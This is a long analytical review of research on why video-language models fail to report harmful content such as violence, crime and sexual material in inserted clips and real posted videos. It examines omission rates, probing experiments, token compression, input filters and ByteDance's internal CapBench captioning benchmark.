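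Cao and colleagues describe this as instability in detection, but it seems more likely that the model has trouble with the category itself. Pornography is visible in almost any frame, whereas a theft may look like someone picking up a bag, and an abduction like two people helping a third into a car. A viewer has to work out who owns the bag and whether the third person is willing, which often requires seeing several moments in sequence. Zhu and colleagues make a similar argument about both crime and violence after finding that models recovered far fewer of these clips than pornographic ones. If that is right, then in some of the crime clips counted as omitted, the model had identified the visible actions correctly but interpreted them as innocent, and a better sampler would not have changed its answer.

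Yet in the main table crime has the lowest average omission rate for short segments and overlays, which is odd because it is the hardest category to recognise. Perhaps the models answer yes more often when asked about crime, a broad word that covers much of what people do on camera. This would also fit the follow-up answers, in which a model reported a crime and then described an ordinary scene. False-alarm rates for each model and category would settle the question, but the only comparison with harmless videos covers LLaVA-Video-7B, which did well on them, and not LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B, which had the lowest omission rates for crime in every condition.

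The experiment also lacks a test with harmless clips, such as a dog or a birthday cake. Without a rate for those clips to compare against, we can't tell whether models overlook harm more often than other things. The nearest substitute is the study by Lee and colleagues, in which models also left many inserted everyday events out of their captions. That study used a different measure, but it suggests that much of what Cao and colleagues found is a general weakness with brief, unrelated material. The cause may have nothing to do with violence, although missing a stabbing can do people more harm than missing an everyday event.

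Cao and colleagues say that the harm was clearly visible to human viewers, and they ruled out single-frame flashes and imperceptible changes. They print example frames but don't report asking anyone to watch the videos. Viewers would almost certainly notice a four-second clip that fills the screen. A small picture in the corner is visible to someone who looks at it, but a person skimming the video on a phone, which is close to the user Cao and colleagues have in mind, might miss it. An overlaid fight could look like a confusing blur to someone who hadn't been told what was in it. Zhu and colleagues write that a human moderator would see the violation immediately, but they don't report testing this either.

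*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), a study of safety filters for video generators, used both an automated judge and a user study, and the two sometimes gave different results. When the frames were in their normal order, a majority of people would also have blocked 87 percent of the clips that the judge had called harmful. When the frames were shuffled, the judge called 54 percent of the clips harmful and people only 11 percent. Cao and colleagues run a smaller risk of such a disagreement because they began with clips already known to be harmful. But the shuffled clips show that assumptions about what people see can fail badly when footage is altered, and the overlays alter it heavily.

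### A wrong denial is not a summary

In their introduction, Cao and colleagues describe the problem as models leaving harmful content out of summaries, and they define HOR as the percentage of harmful clips that "pass unmentioned". But their experiment asked every model directly about the harm, so it counts how often models wrongly denied it.

The omission rate in summaries could be higher or lower than the 91 percent average for yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no answers can understate how often a model mentions harmful content in its captions, as LongVA's did in the study by Lee and colleagues. They can also overstate it, because a direct question draws attention to the harm.

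Cao and colleagues address part of this objection in the conference version, where they say the models still failed with more informative prompts, such as "Describe any violent scenes." They give no numbers, so the failure rate could have stayed at 99 percent or fallen to 60. A user asking for a summary also wouldn't name the kind of harm to look for, as this prompt does.

Their explanation for the failure is that in the short-segment condition the model may never have sampled the harmful frames, in which case no prompt can help. This is true of the unseen segments, but it doesn't cover the segments the model did sample, probably about half of the total at 16 frames, or any of the corner pictures and overlays. A better question might have helped in those cases, and numbers for them would have been the most informative.

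### How far the rates generalise

Each percentage in the main table comes from 200 videos but only 10 harmful clips. If a model fails to recognise one clip, it will probably miss it in all of the roughly 20 videos that contain it, raising the omission rate by about 10 points. A rate of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about ±4 points if the 200 videos were independent, and about ±19 points if the answer depended entirely on the clip. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, and calculating it would require the results for each clip.

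The 100 percent omission rates need the same caution. If a model misses 10 clips out of 10, its true omission rate for clips of that kind could still be as low as 74 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. The high rates recur across five models, three categories and three conditions, so chance can't explain the overall pattern. But a difference of 10 points between two categories could easily come from the choice of clips. Comparisons between models, or between conditions within a category, are somewhat safer because they use the same ten clips.

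Cao and colleagues call LLaVA-Video-178K, the source of the ordinary videos, a benchmark, but its developers built it to train LLaVA-Video. LLaVA-Video-7B may therefore have been trained on some of these videos, paired with descriptions of the originals. That could have made it more likely to describe the original footage and overlook the inserted clips. The effect was probably small, since the model's overall omission rate of 89 percent is slightly below the average for the five models.

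A bigger limitation is the age of the five models, which all date from 2024. Cao and colleagues left out larger models because of hardware limits. They suggest that proprietary models may have the same flaws because their design is similar, but they leave testing this to future work. Their main example is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which by their description samples far fewer frames than Gemini now does by default. In Lee and colleagues' tests with harmless clips, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out far fewer of the inserted events than older open models did, which also suggests that models differ widely.

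No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment on proprietary models or on any released in 2026. The study by Zhu and colleagues comes closest, but it shares three authors with the original and uses four of the same models, with VideoLLaMA3 in place of VideoLLaMA2. It also starts with videos whose harmful content each model had already missed, so it can't confirm or correct the omission rates. A current Gemini model would by default receive several frames of every inserted segment, but nobody seems to have used this method to measure how often it would deny the harm.

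## Experiments that trace where the harm is lost and try to recover it

An omission rate doesn't show which step between the video and the answer lost the harmful content, and each step needs a different remedy. Researchers have looked for traces of that content inside models and have changed individual steps to see whether it reappears in the answer. Their results don't settle how much of the loss comes from compression and how much from the language model's weak use of what it receives.

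### Unseen and suppressed harm

Zhu and colleagues put the distinction between unseen and suppressed harm into symbols. Let S be the set of frames that the model samples and H the set of frames that show the harm. The harm is unseen if

S ∩ H = ∅

which means that no frame belongs to both sets. For suppressed harm, they divide the model into a visual pathway g, which turns the sampled frames into the final visual tokens, and a language model that combines those tokens with the prompt. The harm is suppressed if

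g(sampled frames with the harm) ≈ g(the same video's frames without it)

The language model then receives almost the same tokens whether or not the street clip contains a stabbing, so it gives the same answer.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues also count harm as unseen when only a few harmful frames reach the model. This blurs the distinction, because a model that received one clear frame of the stabbing had something to report.

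Their formula for suppressed harm also leaves out harm that the language model receives but does not use. The tokens with and without the stabbing might differ clearly, and the language model might still write about the guitarist. Zhu and colleagues blame this weak use of visual signals for some omissions, so suppressed harm includes these cases as well as the ones the formula covers, where the visual pathway erases the harm before it reaches the language model.

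### Comparing the encoder with the whole model

To test whether the language model makes weak use of visual information, Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B with SigLIP, its visual encoder. The two did about equally well on 100 harmless videos, but SigLIP did much better on the 100 videos in each harmful category. Cao and colleagues conclude that the encoder preserved the signals of harm and the language model then suppressed them.

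An encoder can't answer questions, so the researchers had to read its output with a probe, usually a small classifier trained on labelled examples. They don't describe how they built theirs. If they trained it, it learned from examples how to separate harmful from harmless content, whereas the full model had to answer a question without such examples.

This could produce a gap even if the full model had lost nothing. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of about 10 percent for harmless videos and 30 percent for harmful ones. It will answer "no" to nearly all of them, yet a classifier with a threshold of 20 percent would separate the two groups well. A developer could correct this strong lean towards "no" by lowering the threshold. A fair comparison would use the probe's labelled training examples to choose a threshold for the model's own probabilities.

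The videos may also have given the probe a shortcut. The harmful ones had a clip inserted and the harmless ones presumably did not, so the probe could have learned to detect a corner picture or a blended image without recognising violence. With only 10 harmful clips per category, it could also have learned to recognise particular clips if the same ones appeared in training and testing. Inserting harmless clips into the harmless videos and testing on clips not used in training would rule out both shortcuts.

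The comparison is reasonable evidence that a usable signal of the harm leaves the encoder, but even a perfect probe couldn't show where that signal is later lost. LLaVA-Video averages neighbouring tokens after the encoder, so the loss could occur during this averaging, in the projector, or in the language model.

### Evidence from harmless material

Cao and colleagues borrowed the comparison from research on image models. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open image-language models with a direct readout of their encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. The full models did far worse than their encoders, often scoring near chance.

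In follow-up tests, Fu and colleagues found that the visual information remained accessible throughout the model, so it had not simply been lost before the answer. Adding learned vectors to the prompt helped a little, with almost no further gain beyond about five vectors. When they trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, training the language model helped most. Because the full models were also trained on the task, this result answers much of the objection that the SigLIP comparison was unfair.

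The result may not carry over to violence, because a language model may use visual information better when there is an ordinary word for it. Exact depth and matching points are hard to put into words, but captions often describe actions like "a man stabs another man".

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, by Takishita, Gala and colleagues, gives some reason to think so. They switched off parts of the attention mechanism in three image-language models and found that the encoder's output already contained semantic information the language model could readily use. They argue that a strong language model can make up for weaknesses in the visual features. The two studies are compatible if language models handle recognisable objects well and fine geometry badly. A stabbing in a small corner picture may involve both objects and geometry.

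Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) extended the question to video in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, accepted at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They distinguish signals that a model never encodes from signals that it encodes but later overrides with its expectations. They trained probes at six points inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find out which had happened.

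For camera movement, such as panning or zooming, the probe at the encoder was right 39 percent of the time on a four-way choice, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Accuracy was no higher later in the model. The encoder's output held little information about camera movement, so no change to the language model could have recovered what was missing.

The pattern was different for detecting whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. A probe at the encoder was right 73 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 66 to 68 percent in the language model's early layers and only 51 to 53 percent in its late layers. The researchers conclude that the language model overrode a signal it had received, which fits their observation that models describe reversed videos as if they were playing forwards.

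The drop inside the language model is the more reliable part of this result, because the researchers used a different kind of probe input for the encoder. But the later probes read only the last visual token, so they would miss any information that had moved to other tokens, such as those of the prompt, by the late layers. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that their attention measurements are correlational and that showing cause would require direct interventions. Such interventions would also be needed to show cause here.

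Another of their tests may help explain why models do badly on theft and abduction. They cut a picture into quarters and showed the quarters either together in one image or one after another as a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 76 percent of the questions correctly with the single image and 40 percent with the video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 48 to 4 percent, while people fell only from 96 to 84 percent. If a model can't connect a hand in one frame with a missing bag in another, it has no signal of a theft to suppress, even though it received every relevant frame.

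Newer models also seem to have improved more at detecting some kinds of insertion than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91 percent of spatial anomalies, such as added objects, but only 31 percent of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames or mixed scenes. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected 19 percent of spatial anomalies and the 72-billion-parameter version detected 56 percent, but both detected only about 3 percent of temporal ones. The old omission rates may therefore overstate the problem in current models more for corner pictures than for short segments. This is only a guess, since Sethuraman and colleagues used no harmful videos.

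Their results do cast doubt on the idea that the wrong denials come from a general habit of saying no. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which answered "no" about most of the harmful clips, agreed with about three quarters of the false claims that a supposed video expert made about a video. Whether the model leans towards yes or no depends on the wording, so a harm test with only one question can't separate what the model recognised from how it responds to that question.

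### Image filters recover very little

Zhu and colleagues tried to recover harmful content that models had missed. They ran five open models with eleven filters meant to clean up the input. Ten filters work on single images, for instance by compressing and rebuilding them or by removing suspicious patches, and the eleventh cleans a sequence of frames together. Of the five test conditions, two come from research on deliberately manipulating frame selection, and the other three are the short segment, corner picture and overlay.

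With three categories of harm, this gives 5 × 11 × 5 × 3 = 825 combinations. Each was tested on 100 videos that the model had missed without a filter. The recovery rate is the share of those videos that the model flags with the filter, so it is zero without one.

Most recovery rates were in single digits, and the average was about 4 percent. The ten highest were all for pornography. One filter recovered 41 percent of the pornographic videos that LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B had missed in one condition.

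The filters were poorly suited to this problem because they were designed to remove small pixel changes added to mislead a model, and the inserted clips contain no such changes. The filters also work only on frames the model has already sampled, so they can't recover harm in the frames it skipped. The video filter also relies on continuous motion between frames, but the 32 sampled frames may be seconds apart. It recovered 3.4 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for the image filters. The experiment is evidence against reusing these tools, but it provides little evidence about what a filter designed for this problem could do.

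Zhu and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in recovery rates each factor explains. The model accounts for 25.4 percent, the category of harm for 9.4 percent, the insertion condition for 7.9 percent and the filter for 3.1 percent. The remaining 54.2 percent comes from combinations of these factors and from chance.

They suggest that choosing a different model may therefore matter more than choosing a different filter. That may be true, but recovery rates are a bad way to compare models, because each model was tested only on videos it had missed. If one model misses 50 of 100 harmful videos and recovers 2 percent of those, it still misses 49. A model that misses 95 and recovers 8 percent still misses about 87, despite its higher recovery rate.

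The recovery rate also has no check on false alarms. Zhu and colleagues counted refusals as detections, and they did not run the filters on harmless videos. A filter that made a model answer "yes" or refuse more often would appear to recover harm even if it had the same effect on harmless videos. Some recoveries could also be borderline answers that almost any change to the picture would have flipped.

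A test of the filtered frames gives some support to this concern. The researchers used SigLIP to measure how closely the frames matched descriptions of the harm before and after filtering. Across eleven filters and two kinds of condition, the match weakened in 20 of 22 cases, and the two increases were only 1.3 and 0.1 percent. DiffPure, one of the two filters that worked best on corner pictures and overlays, weakened the match in those conditions by 18 percent. If it made the harm harder to recognise and still produced more detections, some of those detections may have come from a change in how readily the model answers yes. But SigLIP might have missed a change that helped another model's encoder, so only a test on harmless videos could settle the question.

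### Removing token compression

In the study's most informative experiment, Zhu and colleagues turned compression off, or reduced it as far as the model's design allowed, and repeated the corner-picture and overlay tests with the two best filters. The average recovery rate rose from 4.8 to 11.0 percent.

The table gives each model's average recovery rate in the main experiment, followed by the change in percentage points after the researchers removed compression.

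| Model | Recovery rate in the main experiment | Change for crime | Change for pornography | Change for violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 8.2% | +17.0 | +14.8 | +6.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 7.9% | +4.8 | +28.0 | −4.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 2.4% | 0.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 2.0% | +0.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.1% | +6.5 | +6.8 | +0.2 |

Compression clearly matters for some models. VideoLLaMA3's gain on pornography is large, and it makes sense that extra detail would help most with a category recognisable from a single picture.

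Zhu and colleagues go further and say the experiment confirms that compression is the step that discards the harm. But with compression removed, the models still missed 89 percent of these videos. Zhu and colleagues also say that LLaVA-Video-7B and ShareGPT4Video gained little because they detect almost nothing under any filter, so there was no signal for the extra tokens to restore. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B doesn't fit that explanation, because it had by far the lowest recovery rate in the main experiment but gained more than either of them on crime and pornography.

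The true effect of compression could be larger or smaller than 6 points. These models learned from compressed tokens and may make poor use of a longer, unfamiliar input, which would hide some of the benefit, or the unfamiliar input could simply make them answer "yes" more often. Every run also included a filter, so the experiment doesn't show what removing compression would do by itself.

### Other countermeasures

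Cao and colleagues tried three remedies that need no retraining: sampling more frames, choosing frames by their relevance to the prompt, and having a separate image model check frames for harm. The omission rate remained between 71 and 95 percent. They don't report which remedy or insertion condition produced which rate, so it is unclear whether 71 percent is a large improvement on 99 percent or no improvement.

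Sampling can't explain the failures with corner pictures and overlays. Their explanation is that some coarse sampling is unavoidable because processing every frame is impractical, but catching a 4-second clip doesn't require every frame.

Later work suggests that checking short pieces of video can be much more effective, at least in a different setting. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) tested ways to stop a video generator from showing harmful output. Without protection, the generator released an average of 46 harmful frames out of 81. A video-language model that checked every piece reduced this to 0.9, but it also processed almost every frame of the harmless videos. Having a separate guard decide when to call the model cut the processing to about a fifteenth and let 2.4 harmful frames through.

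Image-only moderators did worse in the same test, letting through 14.2 harmful frames when they checked one frame per second and 9.4 when they checked sixteen. Denser sampling removed only a third of these frames, so sparse sampling did not cause most of the misses. Every detector had the most trouble with harmful actions that depend on the order of events. The test used generated videos, however, and checking a short segment full of harmful content is easier than finding four harmful seconds in a long recording.

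Changing the prompt can also help, but not with every model. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested videos in which harm is implied rather than shown. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 17.9 percent of the harmful videos without a list of harm categories in the prompt and 44.3 percent with one. Its accuracy on harmless videos also rose slightly, so the gain did not come from labeling videos harmful indiscriminately. GPT-5.4 improved only from 11.2 to 14.5 percent overall, and its detection rate for violence fell from 20.0 to 18.3 percent.

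If the video input stayed the same, Gemini must already have had enough information to classify about a quarter of the harmful videos correctly, but did not use it until the prompt changed. This is good evidence that the model made poor use of its input, though implied harm depends more on interpretation than a visible stabbing does. Cao and colleagues had less success with the prompt "Describe any violent scenes", which named the harm but did not list what might count.

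### Whether compression or weak use does more damage

The compression experiment is the best evidence that the visual pathway loses harmful content, since changing that step recovered some of it. The evidence that the language model is responsible is more indirect and comes from the SigLIP comparison, image tasks without harmful content, reversed videos, and Gemini's response to a better prompt. The full-frame overlays add some support, because they should lose less to pooling than a small corner picture, yet models missed them about as often.

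In the five models that Zhu and colleagues tested, compression probably isn't the main cause of the omissions of harmful material shown in corner pictures and overlays, because too many omissions remained after compression was removed. This doesn't establish that the language model caused the rest. The encoder may have failed to interpret a blended image, or the model may never have connected the moments that make an action a crime.

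A better experiment would train the same kind of probe before compression, after compression and at several layers of the language model. It would include harmless insertions and test the probes on clips not used in training. If accuracy fell sharply at compression, developers should use more tokens for each frame. If accuracy stayed high into the language model but the model still answered "no", they should first check whether a different threshold for "yes" fixes the problem, and then work on how the model uses its visual input. If the probe already failed at the encoder, none of these changes would be enough.

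Researchers would also need to intervene, for example by replacing the visual tokens at one layer with those from the same video without the harm. If the answer didn't change, the model wasn't using what the probe found there.

An easier check would be to separate Zhu and colleagues' existing results for the corner pictures and the overlays, which they averaged together when they reported the effect of removing compression. If lost detail is the main problem, most of the gain should come from the corner pictures.

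## Captions of real harmful videos: what they leave out

CapBench, an internal ByteDance test, provides the most direct evidence of how much models leave out when they describe videos that people actually posted. The insertion experiments can't measure this because they used altered footage and relied mostly on direct questions about the harm. Yang and colleagues built CapBench to evaluate UNIVID, their captioning model for moderation. It contains 17,210 videos, of which 11,476 break the platform's rules. The three general-purpose models they tested left out between 45 and 87 percent of the rule-breaking events, and a slightly larger share of the ordinary events in the same videos.

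### How CapBench scores a caption

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the captions. It splits each human-corrected reference caption into at most ten events and marks which events are violating. Each event is a sentence of up to 20 words that includes an action. Gemini then compares the tested model's caption with each event, without watching the video, and counts the event as covered only if the caption entails it.

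Suppose the reference caption for the stabbing on the shopping street yields the six events below. A model writes: "Pedestrians walk along a busy street while a man plays the guitar. Two men scuffle, and one falls to the ground, bleeding, as people gather round."

| Event in the reference | Breaks policy | Covered by the model's caption |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers walk along a street | No | Yes |
| A bus drives past | No | No |
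| A man plays the guitar | No | Yes |
| A man stabs another man with a knife | Yes | No |
| The injured man falls to the ground, bleeding | Yes | Yes |
| A crowd gathers around him | No | Yes |

The caption covers one of the two violating events, so its violation recall is 50 percent. It covers three of the four ordinary events, or 75 percent. The stabbing counts as missed because two men can scuffle without a knife, so a vague mention scores the same as no mention.

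Some omissions may also go uncounted because every event must include an action. For example, the reference may contain no event for a body that lies untouched in the background.

### Recall by type of violation

The table shows the percentage of events that each model's captions covered. The category counts add up to more than 11,476 because a video can break several rules.

| Events | Videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | UNIVID-7B |
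|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2,700 | 63.8 | 45.9 | 17.8 | 56.3 |
| Sexual abuse | 4,339 | 44.3 | 17.4 | 6.9 | 51.3 |
| Mental health | 1,248 | 55.6 | 32.3 | 12.9 | 50.2 |
| Regulated activity | 4,656 | 57.6 | 42.5 | 15.7 | 57.7 |
| Integrity | 624 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 14.2 | 50.1 |
| **All violating events** | 11,476 | **55.1** | **36.1** | **13.0** | **54.3** |
| **Ordinary events in the same videos** | 11,476 | **42.5** | **32.8** | **12.0** | **32.4** |
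| Events in harmless videos | 5,734 | 44.9 | 31.0 | 12.7 | 28.9 |

The categories are broad. "Sexual abuse" includes nudity and consensual sexual activity, "mental health" includes harassment and hateful behaviour, and "integrity" covers misinformation and deception. Yang and colleagues write that UNIVID beat GPT-4.1 in every category, but GPT-4.1 is ahead on integrity in their figures. They also call the OpenAI model GPT-4o in the text and GPT-4.1 in the tables.

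Gemini leads UNIVID by only 0.8 points overall, partly because of the mix of videos. Sexual material accounts for almost a third of the category counts, and it is the only category in which UNIVID has a clear lead. If all five categories counted equally, Gemini's lead would be nearly 5 points.

All three general-purpose models did worst on sexual material. This is surprising because pornography was usually the easiest category for models to recover in the insertion tests. The models may recognise sexual content but not mention it, or the videos may be harder, since ByteDance's rules also cover material such as suggestive dancing, which a model might describe simply as dancing.

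### Harmful events against ordinary ones

On average, no model covered a smaller share of violating events than of ordinary ones, so the results don't show a particular blindness to harm. LLaVA-OneVision covered 13.0 percent of violating events and 12.0 percent of ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 was 3 points better on violating events, and Gemini was almost 13 points better. The models also recalled ordinary events about equally well in harmful and harmless videos, so harm in a video didn't make the rest of the caption noticeably less complete.

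This is the best available evidence that much of the omission of harm happens because models tend to leave things out in general. It also partly supplies the omission rate for harmless events that the insertion tests lacked as a comparison. But for several reasons, it doesn't show that models treat harmful and harmless events alike.

The prompt asked every model to pay attention to details that might violate the platform's content policy, an instruction that a person asking for a summary doesn't give. Without it, recall of violating events might have fallen below recall of ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues report no test with a neutral prompt.

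The prompt pointed towards violating events, which are also likely to be more prominent than other events, so a good caption should mention them far more often. LLaVA-OneVision mentioned both kinds at almost the same rate. Its captions therefore gave almost no priority to harm, although readers who rely on them need that priority.

The wording of the events may have the opposite effect, making violations look harder to report than they are. Gemini had instructions to include any attribute that makes an event a violation, such as a person's age or clothing, so a caption has to match more details to cover such an event.

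Some of the violations are also relatively minor, such as three men riding on a single motorcycle. A general-purpose model that hasn't been given ByteDance's policies has little basis for treating this as more important than the motorcycle's colour. Regulated and high-risk activity is the largest category, so the overall figures are weaker evidence about violence and crime than the size of the test implies.

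Sexual content may be an exception to these averages. GPT-4.1 covered 17.4 percent of violating events in the sexual category, compared with 32.8 percent of ordinary events across all the harmful videos. For LLaVA-OneVision, the figures were 6.9 and 12.0 percent. Yang and colleagues don't break down ordinary events by category, so we can't tell whether GPT-4.1 left out the sexual content in particular or whether its captions of those videos were poor or missing, and so covered just as few of the ordinary events.

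### Refusals and softened descriptions

Yang and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4.1's low score to the 12.9 percent of cases in which proprietary models refused and returned empty captions. They don't say whether this figure covers only GPT-4.1 or Gemini as well.

If GPT-4.1 refused 12.9 percent of the violating videos, and those videos were otherwise typical, its violation recall on the videos it did describe would be 36.1/0.871, or about 41 percent. That is still 13 points below UNIVID, so refusals would explain less than a third of the gap between the two. Refusals would have little effect on the comparison between harmful and ordinary events, because an empty caption omits both.

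Refusals don't fully explain the result for sexual material either. On the same assumption, GPT-4.1 refused about 1,480 videos. If all of them were in the sexual category, they would make up 34 percent of it, and recall on the rest would be about 26 percent. GPT-4.1 would still have left out roughly three quarters of the violating events in the thousands of sexual videos it captioned.

Some of those captions may have mentioned the events in milder language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a paper on how language models treat political figures, calls an explicit refusal "hard censorship" and the silent omission of a viewpoint "soft censorship". Counting refusals measures only hard censorship. CapBench can't isolate soft censorship, because a caption that says two people are "being intimate" and a caption that describes only the furniture can both fail to entail a sexual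 act.

Evidence from text suggests that softening can be much more common than refusal. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions, three times each, without telling it to tone anything down. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, about 0.3 percent.

Ten native speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample on a four-step scale from formal to taboo, without knowing which sentences were the originals. On average, the paraphrases were milder than the originals by 0.87 steps for derogatory sentences and 1.7 steps for taboo ones. Part of this drop is an artefact, since a sentence at the taboo end of the scale can only become milder. But formal sentences, which could only move towards taboo, did so by 0.16 steps, so most of the softening was probably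 real.

A paraphrase that removes a slur is often better than the original, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model that was working from text. This work did not test whether current models soften their descriptions of video in the same way. It does show that a model that rarely refuses may still not describe the material frankly.

Developers have also softened captions on purpose. *ToViLaG* (2023), a paper on offensive output from image models, includes captions from one model before and after its developers "detoxified" it. The original captions mention a man with a bloody mouth and a woman with a bloody face. The detoxified samples describe people sitting on chairs or on the grass, and none mentions blood. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) describes a way to remove explicit concepts from the image encoder. Its developers also tried the method with LLaVA, a captioning model. Both methods aim to stop models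 from producing offensive material, but a moderator who used such a model would not get the description they needed.

### What retraining changed

UNIVID follows the LLaVA-OneVision design and uses a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as its language model. Yang and colleagues trained it first on 1.6 million single-sentence captions, then on 3.2 million longer captions and 2 million question-and-answer pairs, and finally on 100,000 high-quality captions. GPT-4o drafted many of the captions. Annotators corrected factual errors, added missing details, and tied each violation to a specific rule.

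UNIVID covered 54.3 percent of violating events, about four times as many as LLaVA-OneVision. It covered 32.4 percent of ordinary events in the same videos, less than three times as many as LLaVA-OneVision. It therefore learned to write fuller captions and to devote a larger share of them to violations. A version with a 1-billion-parameter language model still covered 52.1 percent of violating events, so the size of the language model mattered little.

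The comparison with LLaVA-OneVision overstates the effect of training data, because the two models also differ in their components. Yang and colleagues' tests on versions of UNIVID isolate this effect better. Training without the "hybrid" data, which appears to be the final set of 100,000 captions, lowered violation recall to 37.5 percent. It also lowered recall on harmless videos, from 28.9 to 15.8 percent, so this data improved captions in general.

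Another version had a violation recall of only 26.1 percent, but the paper's descriptions of its training data conflict. Yang and colleagues write in the text that they trained it only on human-annotated data, but they label it "w/o Human Data" in the table. A platform might spend less on annotators or hire more, depending on which description it followed.

The numbers fit the table better. Compared with the version without hybrid data, violation recall fell by 11.4 points, recall of ordinary events in the same videos fell by 2.6, and recall on harmless videos didn't change. Removing the human work should have this effect, since the annotators' special contribution was to explain why a video broke the rules. Yang and colleagues also blame the poor result on narrow supervision from GPT-4o, which makes sense if only GPT-4o's captions remained.

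They also changed the visual side of the model. A weaker image encoder lowered violation recall by 9.5 points. AnyRes, which preserves spatial detail, made almost no difference, although Cao and colleagues credited it with some of the better results in their insertion tests. This suggests that fine detail matters less in real posts, where the harm often fills much of the frame, than in a small corner picture. The large effect of the training captions also fits the view that models often receive evidence of harm and don't write about it, although UNIVID may have learned to recognise some violations for the first time.

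Part of UNIVID's advantage probably comes from the test. Its training captions and CapBench's references both rely on human corrections and reflect ByteDance's policies, so UNIVID had practice in mentioning what the references mention, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini did not. This is useful to ByteDance, which has put UNIVID at the centre of its moderation system, but it makes the scores a less fair comparison of what the models can see.

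The scores also don't show how often captions of harmless videos include invented violations. On these videos, the references supported 82.3 percent of the events in UNIVID's captions, compared with 86.3 percent for LLaVA-OneVision, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the unsupported events were violations. A model trained to look for rule-breaking could plausibly invent more of them.

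Other training methods may preserve omissions. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a Qwen3-VL model for accurate and complete captions, using captions by Gemini 3.0 Pro as the reference. In the accuracy part of the reward, a true statement earned half as much credit if it was missing from Gemini's caption, so the model would have earned less for mentioning a stabbing that Gemini had left out.

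Gao and colleagues used this method for general captioning and didn't test it on harmful videos. On one set of ordinary clips, the share of the model's statements that were correct rose from 33 to 48 percent, but its recall of events fell from 38.3 to 36.3 percent. Coverage rose on another benchmark, so the method doesn't always produce more omissions. Still, a developer who checks only whether captions are accurate could miss a drop in recall.

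### How far the scores can be trusted

Describing ten events in full at 20 words each would take 200 words, but CapBench limited captions to 150. The limit may have forced Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between events, and the prompt specified which ones to favour. This combination could explain much of the difference between its recall of violating and ordinary events. The limit can't explain LLaVA-OneVision's score, since 150 words is enough for at least seven events and the model covered little more than one in ten.

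Longer captions aren't necessarily more complete. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) compared captions by 23 models with detailed human descriptions of 500 ordinary videos. Across the models, average caption length had almost no correlation with omissions (0.09). The omission score was about 60 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 85 percent for one version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video. Most models omitted more than they invented.

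Gemini's role as judge is a more serious problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro split the references into events, marked the violations and judged every caption, but it was also one of the models tested. It may have been more likely to recognise an event described in its own phrasing. It judged that the references supported 95.2 percent of the events in its own captions of harmless videos, but only 65.5 percent of those in GPT-4.1's. On this measure, GPT-4.1 scored far below LLaVA-OneVision, a much weaker captioner. In the test by Rawal and colleagues, where GPT-4o was the judge, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash differed by only about 3 points on invented content.

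Those were earlier models, and empty captions may also have lowered GPT-4.1's score. Rawal and colleagues also found some reason to trust automated judges. When they replaced GPT-4o with four other models, the rankings stayed much the same, with correlations of at least 0.92, and people who watched the videos agreed with 91 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts. Changing the judge would probably leave LLaVA-OneVision far behind Gemini, but it could easily reverse the 0.8-point difference between Gemini and UNIVID.

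Outside researchers can't run that check because CapBench is an internal test and ByteDance has said it won't release UNIVID's code, weights or training data. This is understandable given how sensitive the videos are, but it means the only large measurement of omissions in real harmful videos comes from the company whose model it was designed to evaluate.

The absolute recall figures also depend on how finely the reference divides a video. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out 15 percent of the original, everyday events, compared with 55 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on CapBench's harmless videos. Lee and colleagues' videos had about six events in 199 seconds, whereas DREAM-1K, the public benchmark on which Yang and colleagues modelled their scoring, has about six in clips averaging 8.9 seconds. A model can easily leave out small actions, such as a turn of the head, that a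 coarser reference wouldn't mention. Comparisons within CapBench are therefore more informative than its absolute percentages.

DREAM-1K's clips are also short enough to help show whether omissions come from gaps between frames. *Tarsier* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, gave GPT-4o 16 frames per clip, or about one every half second. GPT-4o still covered only 35.7 percent of the events. Gaps that short can't explain most of the omissions, so models often leave out ordinary events that they received in some form, just as they do with harmful ones.

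Its references also have faults. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports occasional invented details in them, confused spatial directions, and vague descriptions of people as objects. A correct caption can lose points for not repeating such a mistake. CapBench's references may contain similar errors even though humans corrected them.

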